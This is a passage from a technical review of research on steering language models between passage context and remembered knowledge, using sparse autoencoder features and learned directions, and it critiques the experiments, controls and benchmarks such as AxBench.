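Of the features, 88.1% had a context-versus-memory score of exactly zero, most of them presumably because they were never active on these prompts. Among the rest, 0.5% scored above 0.2 and 0.2% scored below −0.2, or roughly 600 features for context and 250 for memory across 32 layers. The highest-scoring features were most common in the middle layers.

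Xin and colleagues used 500 examples of each behaviour to compute the scores. To check that this was enough, they repeated the selection on different random samples. They measured the overlap as the number of features selected in both samples divided by the number selected in either. The overlap was 0.70 for features scoring above 0.3 and 0.62 for memory features, which score below −0.3. An overlap of 0.62 means that about three-quarters of the memory features selected from one sample were also selected from another. With only 100 examples, the overlaps were 0.44 and 0.35.

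### Sorting the answers

The questions came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The team paired each question with either its original passage or another Wikipedia passage, found by a search system, that didn't contain the correct answer. They prompted the model to answer from the passage, or to output "Unknown" if the passage had no relevant information.

They ran the model with and without the passage and compared the two answers. An answer counted as memory-based if it stayed the same and didn't appear in the passage. It counted as context-based if it changed and the new answer did appear there. The paper illustrates this with the question "Saint Helena was an important port of which company?":

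| Passage about Saint Helena | Answer without the passage | Answer with the passage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| the island processed flax and now depends on aid from the British government | East India Company | East India Company | memory |
| the Royal Mail Ship ran between the island and Cape Town | East India Company | Royal Mail Ship | context |

These labels may partly reflect whether the passage is relevant, rather than where the answer came from. If the model already knows the correct answer and receives the original passage, its answer can't be labelled memory-based, because the passage contains it too. Memory-based answers therefore occur mostly with irrelevant passages, while context-based answers can occur with either kind. A feature that responds to whether the passage contains an answer could then score high on separation without having anything to do with memory. For steering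 towards memory, the team used only questions on which an irrelevant passage had misled the model. They don't specify whether the 500 detection examples were restricted in the same way.

### Amplifying one feature

The edit adds a multiple $\alpha$ of one feature's decoder vector at one layer. Because He and colleagues scaled every decoder vector to length 1, $\alpha$ is the distance the edit moves the residual stream. Xin and colleagues used 100 validation examples to choose $\alpha$ for each feature, within a range of 1 to 80. In a trial with 30 features for each objective, this range covered about 95% of successful edits, and they warn that larger values can destabilise the output. They don't compare these distances with the features' usual activations, so the edits may go well beyond anything the model produces by itself.

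As printed, the formula adds the vector to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original residual stream. If the experiments followed the formula, they would have discarded whatever the SAE failed to capture. For a wider SAE at layer 15, He and colleagues found that using reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.162. Xin and colleagues also steered with random features as a control. Those runs would have had the same reconstruction error, so that error can't explain why the selected features did better.

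The steering had four objectives, each with 300 test questions: from memory to context, from context to memory, from refusal to an answer, and from an answer to refusal. In each layer, the team tested every feature that scored above 0.3 or below −0.3, depending on the objective, and added the next best if fewer than three qualified. They then tested the same number of random features.

Steering towards the context worked best in the early and middle layers, where some features succeeded on nearly 100% of the questions. Steering towards memory worked mainly in the middle layers, and no feature reached 80%. The selected features consistently outperformed random ones, both on average and when comparing the best feature of each kind.

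SpARE was also less effective at switching answers to memory than to the context, but part of the gap in this experiment comes from the scoring. An edit towards memory counted as a success only if the model gave the correct answer, while an edit towards the context counted if the output had a ROUGE-1 score above 0.5 with the passage.

ROUGE-1 measures how many single words two texts share. It has several versions, and the paper doesn't specify which one it uses. A two-word answer covers only 2% of a 100-word passage, so a score above 0.5 makes sense only if it is the share of the answer's words that occur in the passage. Any phrase copied from the passage would then pass. In the paper's example, steering changes "East India Company" to "British government", which counts as a success. "Rope and string" would also have passed, because the same passage mentions them.

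### Distraction instead of contradiction

"British government" is not a faithful answer, because the passage doesn't support it as an answer to the question. The passage also doesn't contradict the model's memory, since Saint Helena can depend on British aid today and still have been a port of the East India Company. In NQ-Swap, by contrast, the passage and the model's memory can't both be right.

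The misleading passages in this experiment therefore often test distraction instead of a knowledge conflict. Distraction is common even without a contradiction. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), an earlier study found that six models dropped an answer they knew in over 60% of cases when the prompt included an unrelated passage. In *The Mechanics of Interference*, Giannetti, Trappolini and colleagues treat such distracting passages as a separate problem.

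The experiment shows that a single direction can make the model replace a remembered answer with words from a passage. Random directions did this less often, so the effect isn't just from disturbing the model. But the experiment can't show how the model chooses between two incompatible claims. Zhang and colleagues later came closer to that question by testing single features of Llama 3.1 8B on swapped answers.

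The most effective features may not be specific to memory. One feature in layer 13 and another in layer 14 are among the examples that succeeded more than 90% of the time, both at turning memory answers into context answers and at turning refusals into answers. A feature that only switched the model between context and memory would have no obvious reason to affect refusals. Both results would make sense if the features made the passage seem relevant or encouraged copying.

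Their practical value depends on whether the passage is trustworthy. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, discuss this experiment alongside SpARE and argue that researchers should measure source preference and correctness separately. They recommend testing each edit when the passage is trustworthy and when it isn't, and likewise for memory. In the Saint Helena example, steering towards the context replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, while steering towards memory changes "Royal Mail Ship" back to the correct "East India Company".

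Lamsiyah and colleagues also give a small example of how an edit can succeed without revealing how the model normally works. Suppose the residual stream has three entries, and the output depends only on the sum of the second and third:

| | Residual stream | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Prompt B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Prompt B after the edit | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The edit adds a vector along the direction (1, 1, 0) and gives prompt B the same output as prompt A. A feature with this direction would also distinguish the two prompts, because their first entries differ. But the first entry doesn't affect the output, and the second is normally zero, so the natural difference in output comes entirely from the third, which the edit doesn't change. A feature can therefore have a high separation score and allow a successful edit while playing no part in the model's usual computation.

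### Other models, longer prompts and a different refusal word

Xin and colleagues then tested whether the features still worked under three changes:

| What changed | Objectives tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| instruction-tuned model instead of base model | source choice and refusal | similar success rates |
| up to five documents instead of one | refusal only | at least about 80% success on average |
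| refusal word "NULL" instead of "Unknown" | refusal only | features from layers 12 to 19 held up better, later ones fell to about 0% |

In the first test, they took the best features from the base model and added them to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version further trained to follow instructions. Success rates were similar and varied across layers in much the same way. The one clear difference was that early-layer features were better at making the instruction-tuned model refuse.

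This agrees with earlier evidence that instruction tuning preserves many internal directions. Ferrando et al. found features in the base version of Gemma 2 2B that also affected the chat version. Amplifying the feature for unknown names made the chat model refuse almost every question about made-up or obscure entities. He et al. found that their SAEs worked about as well on the instruction-tuned Llama model as on the base model, except in the last layer.

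The test with several documents used only features with success rates above 90% on one document. The team steered them in both directions, from refusal to an answer and from an answer to refusal. The lowest average success rate for any number of documents was around 80%, which suggests that longer prompts don't stop the features from affecting refusal. The test doesn't show whether the features for context and memory also keep working with several documents, for example when one document supports the model's memory and another contradicts it.

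In the third test, the team checked whether the features represented the decision to refuse or just the word "Unknown". They changed the instruction to have the model output "NULL" when the passage had no relevant information. They selected 300 questions that the model answered from the passage under both instructions, then steered it towards refusal with eleven features that had worked more than 90% of the time with "Unknown". Features from layers up to 19 often made the model output "NULL", though their success rates varied, while those from layers 22 to 31 almost never did.

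The outputs for one question suggest why. The passage was about infrared remote controls, and the question was what "IRC" stands for. Without steering, the model answered "Infrared Remote Control". The results with some of the features were:

| Layer of the feature | Output |
|---|---|
| 15 | NULL |
| 22 | "Infrared", followed by "often overlooked" again and again |
| 29 | Unknown |
| 30 | Unknown yet |
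| 31 | "Unknown", repeated |
| 31 | None of above |

Several of the later features seem to promote "Unknown", or words with a similar meaning, whatever the prompt asks for. This would also explain why features in the last three layers looked so effective at causing refusals in the main experiment.

Xin and colleagues conclude that early layers are more likely to hold the underlying decision, while later layers deal with particular words or tasks. They use "early" loosely, for layers 12 to 19 of a 32-layer model. The conclusion also rests on refusal, where every successful output is the same word. A feature for following the context can't succeed by promoting a single word, because the right words differ between passages. It could still depend on the wording of the prompt, but the team didn't test that.

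### Attention in the retrieval heads

To find out how the edits change the answer, Xin and colleagues looked at *retrieval heads*, attention heads that copy words from the prompt into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified these by hiding a short, unrelated sentence in a long text and asking the model a question about it. A head copies a token if it attends most strongly to that token in the hidden sentence just as the model produces the same token in its answer. The head's retrieval score is

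$$\frac{\text{number of different tokens the head copies}}{\text{number of different tokens in the hidden sentence}}$$

If the sentence has ten different tokens and the head copies nine of them, its score is 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and found that only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered every model's result on the task below 50%, whereas switching off random heads had much less effect. When a model answered from memory without writing out its reasoning, switching off retrieval heads made little difference.

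Xin and colleagues adapted the score to the first token of each answer, using 1,000 questions with five documents each. They chose the four heads that stood out most, one each in layers 16, 20, 24 and 26. These heads attended strongly to the document before context answers, but less before memory answers and refusals. Before context answers, they also attended little to the word "Unknown" in the instructions.

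Steering with features that made the model follow the context increased attention to the document and reduced attention to "Unknown", while steering with features that made it refuse did the opposite. The team reported no significant change for four random features. They didn't report the same measurement for steering from context to memory, so it is unclear whether this steering also works through attention to the document. Zhang and colleagues later found in another model that effective context features increase attention to the answer in the passage.

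The random features are a weak control here because they came from layers 17, 18, 20 and 21. An edit can only affect later layers, so none of them could have changed the head in layer 16, and only two could have changed the head in layer 20. The context-following features in the comparison all came from layers 1 to 15, before all four heads. A fairer control would use random features from the same layers as the selected ones.

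Four heads may also be too few to describe copying in general. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that this kind of score can miss heads that retrieve information by meaning instead of copying exact words, and cites evidence that the selected heads don't carry over well to other subjects. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites Li and colleagues' related finding that heads favouring context and heads favouring memory can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

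Xin and colleagues present the shift in attention as direct evidence that the features cause the change in behaviour. The steering experiment already shows that the edits change the answers, but the attention measurements don't establish that the edits work through these heads. The edits might change the answers in some other way and shift the heads' attention as a side effect. Researchers could test this by steering the model while holding the four heads' attention at its original values. If the answers still changed, the edits would be working at least partly through other parts of the model.

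## One direction or many features: results from late 2024 to January 2026

In November 2024, a month after SpARE appeared, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) reported in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* that one direction in one layer could switch a model between its context and its memory. They learned the direction from the model's answers, without an SAE. Neither SpARE nor Xin and colleagues' single-feature experiments showed that steering source choice requires sparse features.

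### A task that names the source

Zhao and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the model answered from the context or from its memory. Minder and colleagues instead told the model which source to use. A typical prompt contains the statement that the capital of France is London, the instruction "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context", and a question about the capital of France. The correct answer is Paris with the first instruction and London with the second. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the instruction, so a difference in the model's activity can't come from the question or the passage. SpARE's two groups of prompts contain different questions, so a difference in activity between them could come from the questions.

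The team scored the model by *pair accuracy*, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions, so a model that always follows the passage scores zero. The passages came from BaseFakepedia, a collection of paragraphs that a language model wrote around false facts. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could do the task reliably. Without fine-tuning, it scored about 88% when the prompt included ten worked examples.

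To find where the model processes the instruction, Minder and colleagues ran it on both prompts of a pair and copied the attention blocks' outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying these outputs for layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But the context answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so the copied outputs seem to carry the choice of source rather than the answer. In further tests, the memory answer and the context answer reached the last token through different sets of layers, and both needed layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest that the model selects a source by layer 16 and that later layers then load the matching answer. Zhao and colleagues' source-choice probes for the closely related Llama 3 8B also peaked around layer 16 or 17.

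### Setting one number

The team then looked for a single direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length 1, in the residual stream after layer 16. The dot product $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ measures how far the last token's vector $\mathbf{h}$ extends along that direction. During training, they replaced this value with the one from the partner prompt and left the rest of $\mathbf{h}$ unchanged. They adjusted $\mathbf{u}$ until the model gave the partner's answer, keeping the model's weights fixed.

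Once $\mathbf{u}$ is known, the partner prompt is unnecessary, because an experimenter can set the value to a constant $c$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{u} + c\,\mathbf{u}$$

For Llama, the team set the value to 6 for context and −6 for memory. Suppose $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{h} = (2, 1)$, so the current value along $\mathbf{u}$ is 2. Setting it to 6 adds four times $\mathbf{u}$ and gives (4.4, 4.2). Setting it to −6 subtracts eight times $\mathbf{u}$ and gives (−2.8, −5.4). The size of the change depends on the starting value, so this edit adapts to each prompt, as SpARE's does.

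The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83% when the team removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value by hand, compared with 95% when it received the instruction. The same direction also worked in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without fine-tuning, which reached 73%, far above its score with written instructions. The base model scored 0% without worked examples, which the team attributes to its not being trained to follow instructions. With ten examples, it scored higher than the steered fine-tuned model. The direction therefore seems to exist before any training on the task. The team found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

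Training selected $\mathbf{u}$ for its effect on the answer, so a successful edit alone doesn't prove that the model normally uses it. As further evidence, Minder and colleagues report that across different versions of Llama 3.1 8B, pair accuracy correlated strongly (0.908) with how far apart the values along $\mathbf{u}$ were under the two instructions. But the prompts in that comparison name a source. A direction for obeying an instruction about the context could produce the same correlation without controlling which source the model uses when no instruction is present.

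The direction's effect also depends on the task. It worked better when the model could copy its answer from the passage than when the passage changed only one step of a calculation. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) applied the method to other tasks in which a model's expectations cause errors. Steering towards the context had almost no effect, and changing the steering strength only lowered accuracy.

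### Cases that need two numbers

A passage can also agree with the model's memory or supply a missing piece of the answer. In *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) argue that a single direction can't describe these cases. Suppose the value along that direction is the strength of the context minus the strength of memory. Strengths of 3 and 1 then give the same value as 5 and 3, although both sources contribute more in the second case.

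When they measured answers along a single direction, the values for conflicting, supportive and complementary passages overlapped and averaged close to zero, so they learned two perpendicular directions, one for each source. When they set the values along both directions and gave no instruction, the answers matched those of the instructed models in 82.7% to 96.0% of cases, depending on the model, dataset and setting. The main results don't include corresponding scores for one direction, so it is unclear how much the second direction improves steering. One number may still be enough to choose between two incompatible answers, but measuring how much each source contributed plausibly needs two.

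### Is copying easier to induce than recall?

In January 2026, Farahani and colleagues built another single direction, but from averages and without fine-tuning the model. Their dataset has 7,642 items covering 27 relations, such as which continent a place is on. For each item, GPT-5 mini wrote two short sentences containing the same wrong answer. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, one places it in "the continent of Dublin", while the other is about gardening in Dublin and doesn't mention the ridge.

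They averaged the residual stream vectors for each kind of sentence at a chosen layer and position, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{irrelevant}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{relevant}} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model treat the passage as irrelevant and use its memory, and a negative $\alpha$ should make it copy from the passage. However, the irrelevant sentences also never name the subject of the question, and the instructions to GPT-5 mini specified everyday topics such as cooking, weather and gardening. The vector could partly reflect these two differences as well as relevance.

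The team tested three small instruction-tuned models on questions from PopQA and EntityQuestions that each model could answer both from memory and by copying. To test recall, they gave the model a sentence that asserted a wrong answer and counted a switch to the true answer as a success. To test copying, they gave it a sentence that only mentioned a name, such as a note that official logs include an entry for it, and counted answering with that name as a success. The sentence doesn't support the name as an answer, so this test measures copying rather than faithfulness.

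These are the highest exact-match scores over all layers on PopQA, with $\alpha = 30$ for recall and −3 for copying:

| Model | Recall, question first | Copying, question first | Recall, passage first | Copying, passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 66% | 34% | 54% | 3% |
| T5Gemma 2B | 74% | 46% | 70% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 25% | 15% | 52% | 8% |

Recall scored higher in every comparison, and also on EntityQuestions. The paper's conclusion that copying is easier to induce is based on three other observations, each with a weakness.

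Copying needed a smaller strength, though the tenfold difference is rough because the team tried only strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100 in each direction. Copying also disturbed the text less, as measured by *perplexity*, which rises when a model assigns the text a lower probability. But a vector added at ten times the strength would probably do more damage whatever its purpose.

Third, steering towards copying worked when the team edited the subject of the question, the wrong answer in the passage or the last token, but steering towards recall worked only at the wrong answer. Farahani and colleagues conclude that the model is already following the passage by the last token. But Minder and colleagues edited only the last token, and their pair accuracy of 83% means that at least 83% of questions got the memory answer when they steered towards memory. Steering towards memory at the last token can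 therefore work, at least for some models and directions.

The team attributes the asymmetry to attention. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the vector at the wrong answer reduced later attention to that word and increased attention to the subject of the question, after which the true answer became more probable. They call this "jamming". Steering towards copying drew attention back to the passage. On this account, copying only has to strengthen a signal from a word in the prompt, while recall has to suppress that signal and then rely on a weaker one from memory. This resembles Ortu and colleagues' finding that some attention heads favour the true answer mainly by suppressing the false one.

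The prompt could also cause some of the asymmetry. It instructed the model to copy the exact answer from the context if it was there, and to use its own knowledge only if it was not. Steering towards recall therefore had to overcome an instruction that already favoured copying. Farahani and colleagues list the prompt's wording among their limitations.

In the sparse-feature studies, steering towards context succeeded more often than steering towards memory, both for SpARE and for Xin and colleagues' single features. Islam and colleagues' two directions also matched the instructed answers more often when set to favour context, in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, although the gap was only 0.8 to 7.5 percentage points. The required strengths don't show the same pattern, as SpARE used equal strengths in both directions for the Llama models and a larger one towards context for Gemma.

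Steering towards memory can't succeed if the model never learned the fact. Farahani and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions that each model could answer from memory, which may help explain why their exact-match scores for recall were so high.

### How one direction could fit with many features

The sparse features and the single direction might be related in at least three ways. First, the features could be parts of the direction. An SAE might split $\mathbf{u}$ among several decoder vectors, and adding those vectors would put it back together. For SpARE, the relevant sum is

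$$\mathbf{s} = \sum_i z_{C,i}\,\mathbf{f}_i - \sum_i z_{M,i}\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

which adds the context features at their target values and subtracts the memory features at theirs. If this account is right, $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ should point in nearly the same direction, giving a cosine close to 1. Individual features could align less well. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) each have a cosine of 0.6 with (1, 0), but their sum has a cosine of 1. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so even 0.2 would be well above chance.

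Second, the features could be earlier steps in computing the value along $\mathbf{u}$. A feature in an early layer might represent that the passage is relevant, and later blocks might turn this into a higher value along $\mathbf{u}$. The early feature's decoder vector could then be almost perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$. Xin and colleagues' context features from layers before 16 would fit this account, as would Zhang and colleagues' finding that amplifying one feature raises others in later layers. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) suggests a similar sequence for recall. The paper reports two subspaces in Qwen2.5-1.5B that carry remembered facts, one tied to the current phrase and one independent of the current token. It proposes that attention moves facts from the first to the second across layers.

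Third, some features could be artifacts of how researchers labelled the examples. They would separate the groups by an incidental difference, such as the topic of the questions, without influencing whether the model follows its context or its memory.

| Test | Parts of the direction | Steps that feed it | Products of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ | high | possibly near zero | near zero |
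| Effect of editing the features on the value along $\mathbf{u}$ | immediate | appears in later layers | little or none |
| Steering while holding the value along $\mathbf{u}$ fixed | stops working | stops working | never worked |
| Selecting features again on differently built examples | mostly the same features | mostly the same features | different features |

Features in the same set could belong to different columns. The third account is unlikely for Xin and colleagues' most effective features, since random features did worse. It could still hold for many of SpARE's features, which the team never tested individually.

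No published study appears to have measured the cosine between $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{s}$. The nearest evidence comes from the version of SpARE that added a fixed amount of this kind of sum to every prompt, which barely changed the answers. If $\mathbf{s}$ pointed along $\mathbf{u}$, a large enough multiple should have worked, so this is some evidence against the first account. However, Zhao and colleagues may have used too small a multiple, and a fixed addition also preserves differences between prompts. Adding 6 to starting values of −10 and 2 gives −4 and 8, whereas Minder and colleagues' edit would set both to 6.

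*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features' steering performance correlates with the similarity of their representations, and that adding similar features to a steering vector improves the vector. We would expect this if an SAE had split one direction into several features, but features can be similar without aligning with $\mathbf{u}$.

Comparing $\mathbf{u}$ directly with the decoder vectors avoids two problems with an apparently simpler test, which is to pass $\mathbf{u}$ through the SAE and see which features become active. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why that test would mislead. They encoded a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The strongest feature had an activation of 95.04,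 but it also reached 89.06 when they encoded a vector of zeros. The steering vector was so short that the encoder's learned offsets largely determined the result. SAEs also can't assign negative activations, although a steering vector may work partly by reducing a feature.

Even then, a low cosine wouldn't rule out an effect through $\mathbf{u}$, because the edits can be large. Xin and colleagues used the same model family as Minder and colleagues and moved the residual stream by up to 80 units. At layer 16, an edit of 60 units with a cosine of 0.1 would change the value along $\mathbf{u}$ by 6, half the distance between the memory and context settings. An edit of the same size in a typical random direction would change it by about 1.

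## 2025 and 2026: do sparse features steer better than simpler methods?

SpARE outscored its dense baselines on knowledge conflicts, but SAE features did much worse in a broader comparison three months later, in January 2025. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues reported that prompting, fine-tuning and even a simple difference between average activations steered models better. Other researchers replied that the benchmark had amplified the wrong features. *AxBench* chose features by what activates them, and SpARE also selects features by when they are active, so the dispute matters for SpARE too.

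### AxBench

AxBench measures whether a method can bring a concept into a model's answer without making the answer worse. The concepts are descriptions of SAE features from two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models. For each concept, the SAE method amplifies the single feature described.

A judge model gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero:

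$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

In one example from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), Gemma, with an "alcohol" feature amplified, correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This response got 2 points for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. In another example, with a "China" feature amplified, Gemma answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. That response got no points for the instruction and scored zero overall.

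These are the AxBench scores for Gemma 2 9B, out of a maximum of 2:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA, small trained additions to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature matched by its description | 0.191 | 0.140 |
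| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Like Zhao and colleagues' version of ActAdd, the difference of means subtracts one average activation from another. It beat the SAE features clearly at layer 20 but only narrowly at layer 31.

For the last row, Wu, Arora and colleagues chose the feature whose activation best separated texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. This worked no better than using the descriptions. SpARE selects features on a similar principle.

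### Input features and output features

In May 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that a feature's activations show what it responds to, but not what amplifying it does. They distinguished *input features*, which respond to particular words in the prompt, from *output features*, which make the model produce particular words.

To tell them apart, they multiply a feature's decoder vector by the model's output matrix, after a normalisation step, and list the 20 tokens with the highest scores. They then take up to 100 texts on which the feature is strongly active. The *input score* is the share of these texts in which the token with the highest activation is on the list.

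For the *output score*, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They then find the highest-ranked token from the list among the model's predictions for the next word:

$$P = \left(1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\text{vocabulary size}}\right)\times\text{probability}, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$$

A score near 1 means that the model will almost certainly produce a token from the list.

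For example, a layer 8 feature whose list consists of variants of "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it after "She saw a" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

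Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input features were most common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. Middle-layer features generally scored low on both measures, and few features anywhere scored high on both.

Next, they counted how many tokens from a feature's list appeared in short steered texts. The average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen features made no significant difference. Some of this gain is expected because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

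AxBench is a more independent test. These are their results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement by comparing the filtered features with the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140. The gain over the team's own unfiltered scores is smaller, at 86% for layer 20 and 21% for layer 31.

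Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions, or because scores from a judge model are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The order of averaging may matter too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as taking the harmonic mean for each answer, whereas Arad and colleagues first average each rating over several answers. Suppose one answer has ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another has 0, 2 and 2. Each answer has a harmonic mean of zero, but their average ratings of 1, 1 and 2 have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first never lowers the result, so it is risky to compare the filtered features directly with LoRA or ReFT-r1 in the original table.

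### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs at six levels of sparsity on three models. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from example texts and then use its description to predict which other texts would activate the feature. They measured steering with AxBench's scoring, using 100 concepts per SAE.

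They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Leaving aside ties, this is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54. The distinction between input and output features would predict a weak link, since this interpretability score only concerns when a feature is active.

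Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to choose features that needs no list of tokens. They amplify a feature and measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changes:

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\text{after}} + \log p_{\text{before}}$$

If the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C$ is −1.39. They look for large changes in either direction, test groups of such features and keep the best group for each SAE. The average steering scores were:

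| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but this is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Dividing one method's score by the other's gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%.

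After this selection, tau fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't help predict steering among the most effective features. However, each SAE's score was now based on fewer features and was probably noisier, and noise alone would lower tau.

### Matching features to labels

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen brought SAE features close to AxBench's LoRA scores by replacing the features' automatically written descriptions with tags from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A feature matched a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the words in posts with that tag, and rarely in other posts. The researchers discarded tags with few posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches.

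They steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, tuning the strength separately for each match. The features from several forums scored lower than prompting but about as high as the LoRA reference, even at layer 17, which the researchers had not used to develop the method.

Dropping the output score reduced performance only modestly. Features chosen by correlation can therefore steer well, although a similar attempt in AxBench failed. One difference is that Wu, Arora and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the tags that the SAE represented best. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on AxBench's concepts, so some of the tags may have been easier.

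The LoRA reference may also have been weak. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports an AxBench score of 0.914 for LoRA with a tuned learning rate on Gemma 2 2B. The comparison with 0.602 and 0.580 is rough because those scores are for the 9B model.

The other two replies to AxBench have the same limitation, because discarding a feature also discards its concept. They show that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE has a good feature for any particular concept. If an SAE represents source choice poorly, someone who wants to control source choice can't switch to an easier concept.

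Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well with the public SAEs from He and colleagues. Xin and colleagues had used the same SAEs to find single features that changed whether the model answered from its context or its memory. Success at inserting concepts and success at changing the source of an answer therefore don't predict each other.

### What this means for source choice

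Some of SpARE's features may be input features. For example, if the model tends to answer from memory when an altered passage is clumsily worded, a feature that responds to clumsy wording could be more active before answers from memory. Amplifying that feature would not necessarily make the model use its memory.

The output score would be a poor filter for such features because it requires a fixed list of words, whereas a feature for following the passage should promote "Taiwan" for one question and "Patrick Denham" for another. The score would instead favour features like the late-layer ones that made Xin and colleagues' model say "Unknown". Arad and colleagues also found low scores on both measures in the middle layers, where steering the choice of source works best.

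A more suitable score would amplify each feature on a set of knowledge conflicts and average the change in

$$\log\frac{P(C)}{P(M)}$$

If the context answer's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.5 while the memory answer's fell from 0.6 to 0.25, the natural log of their ratio would rise by 1.79. Xin and colleagues' tests of individual features come close to this. Zhang and colleagues later selected features by their effects on one another.

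*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* gives more direct evidence that ranking features by correlation misses good combinations. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers built 32 feature sets, each containing the 50 top-ranked features and another 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100 features.

The same paper compares sparse and dense methods on knowledge conflicts, giving these success rates:

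| | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1% | 41.1% |
| Dense difference of averages | 63.6% | 60.3% |
| Direction from a linear probe | 65.4% | 42.4% |
| SAE features with the largest difference in average activation | 68.5% | 58.5% |
| SpARE | 69.7% | 59.8% |

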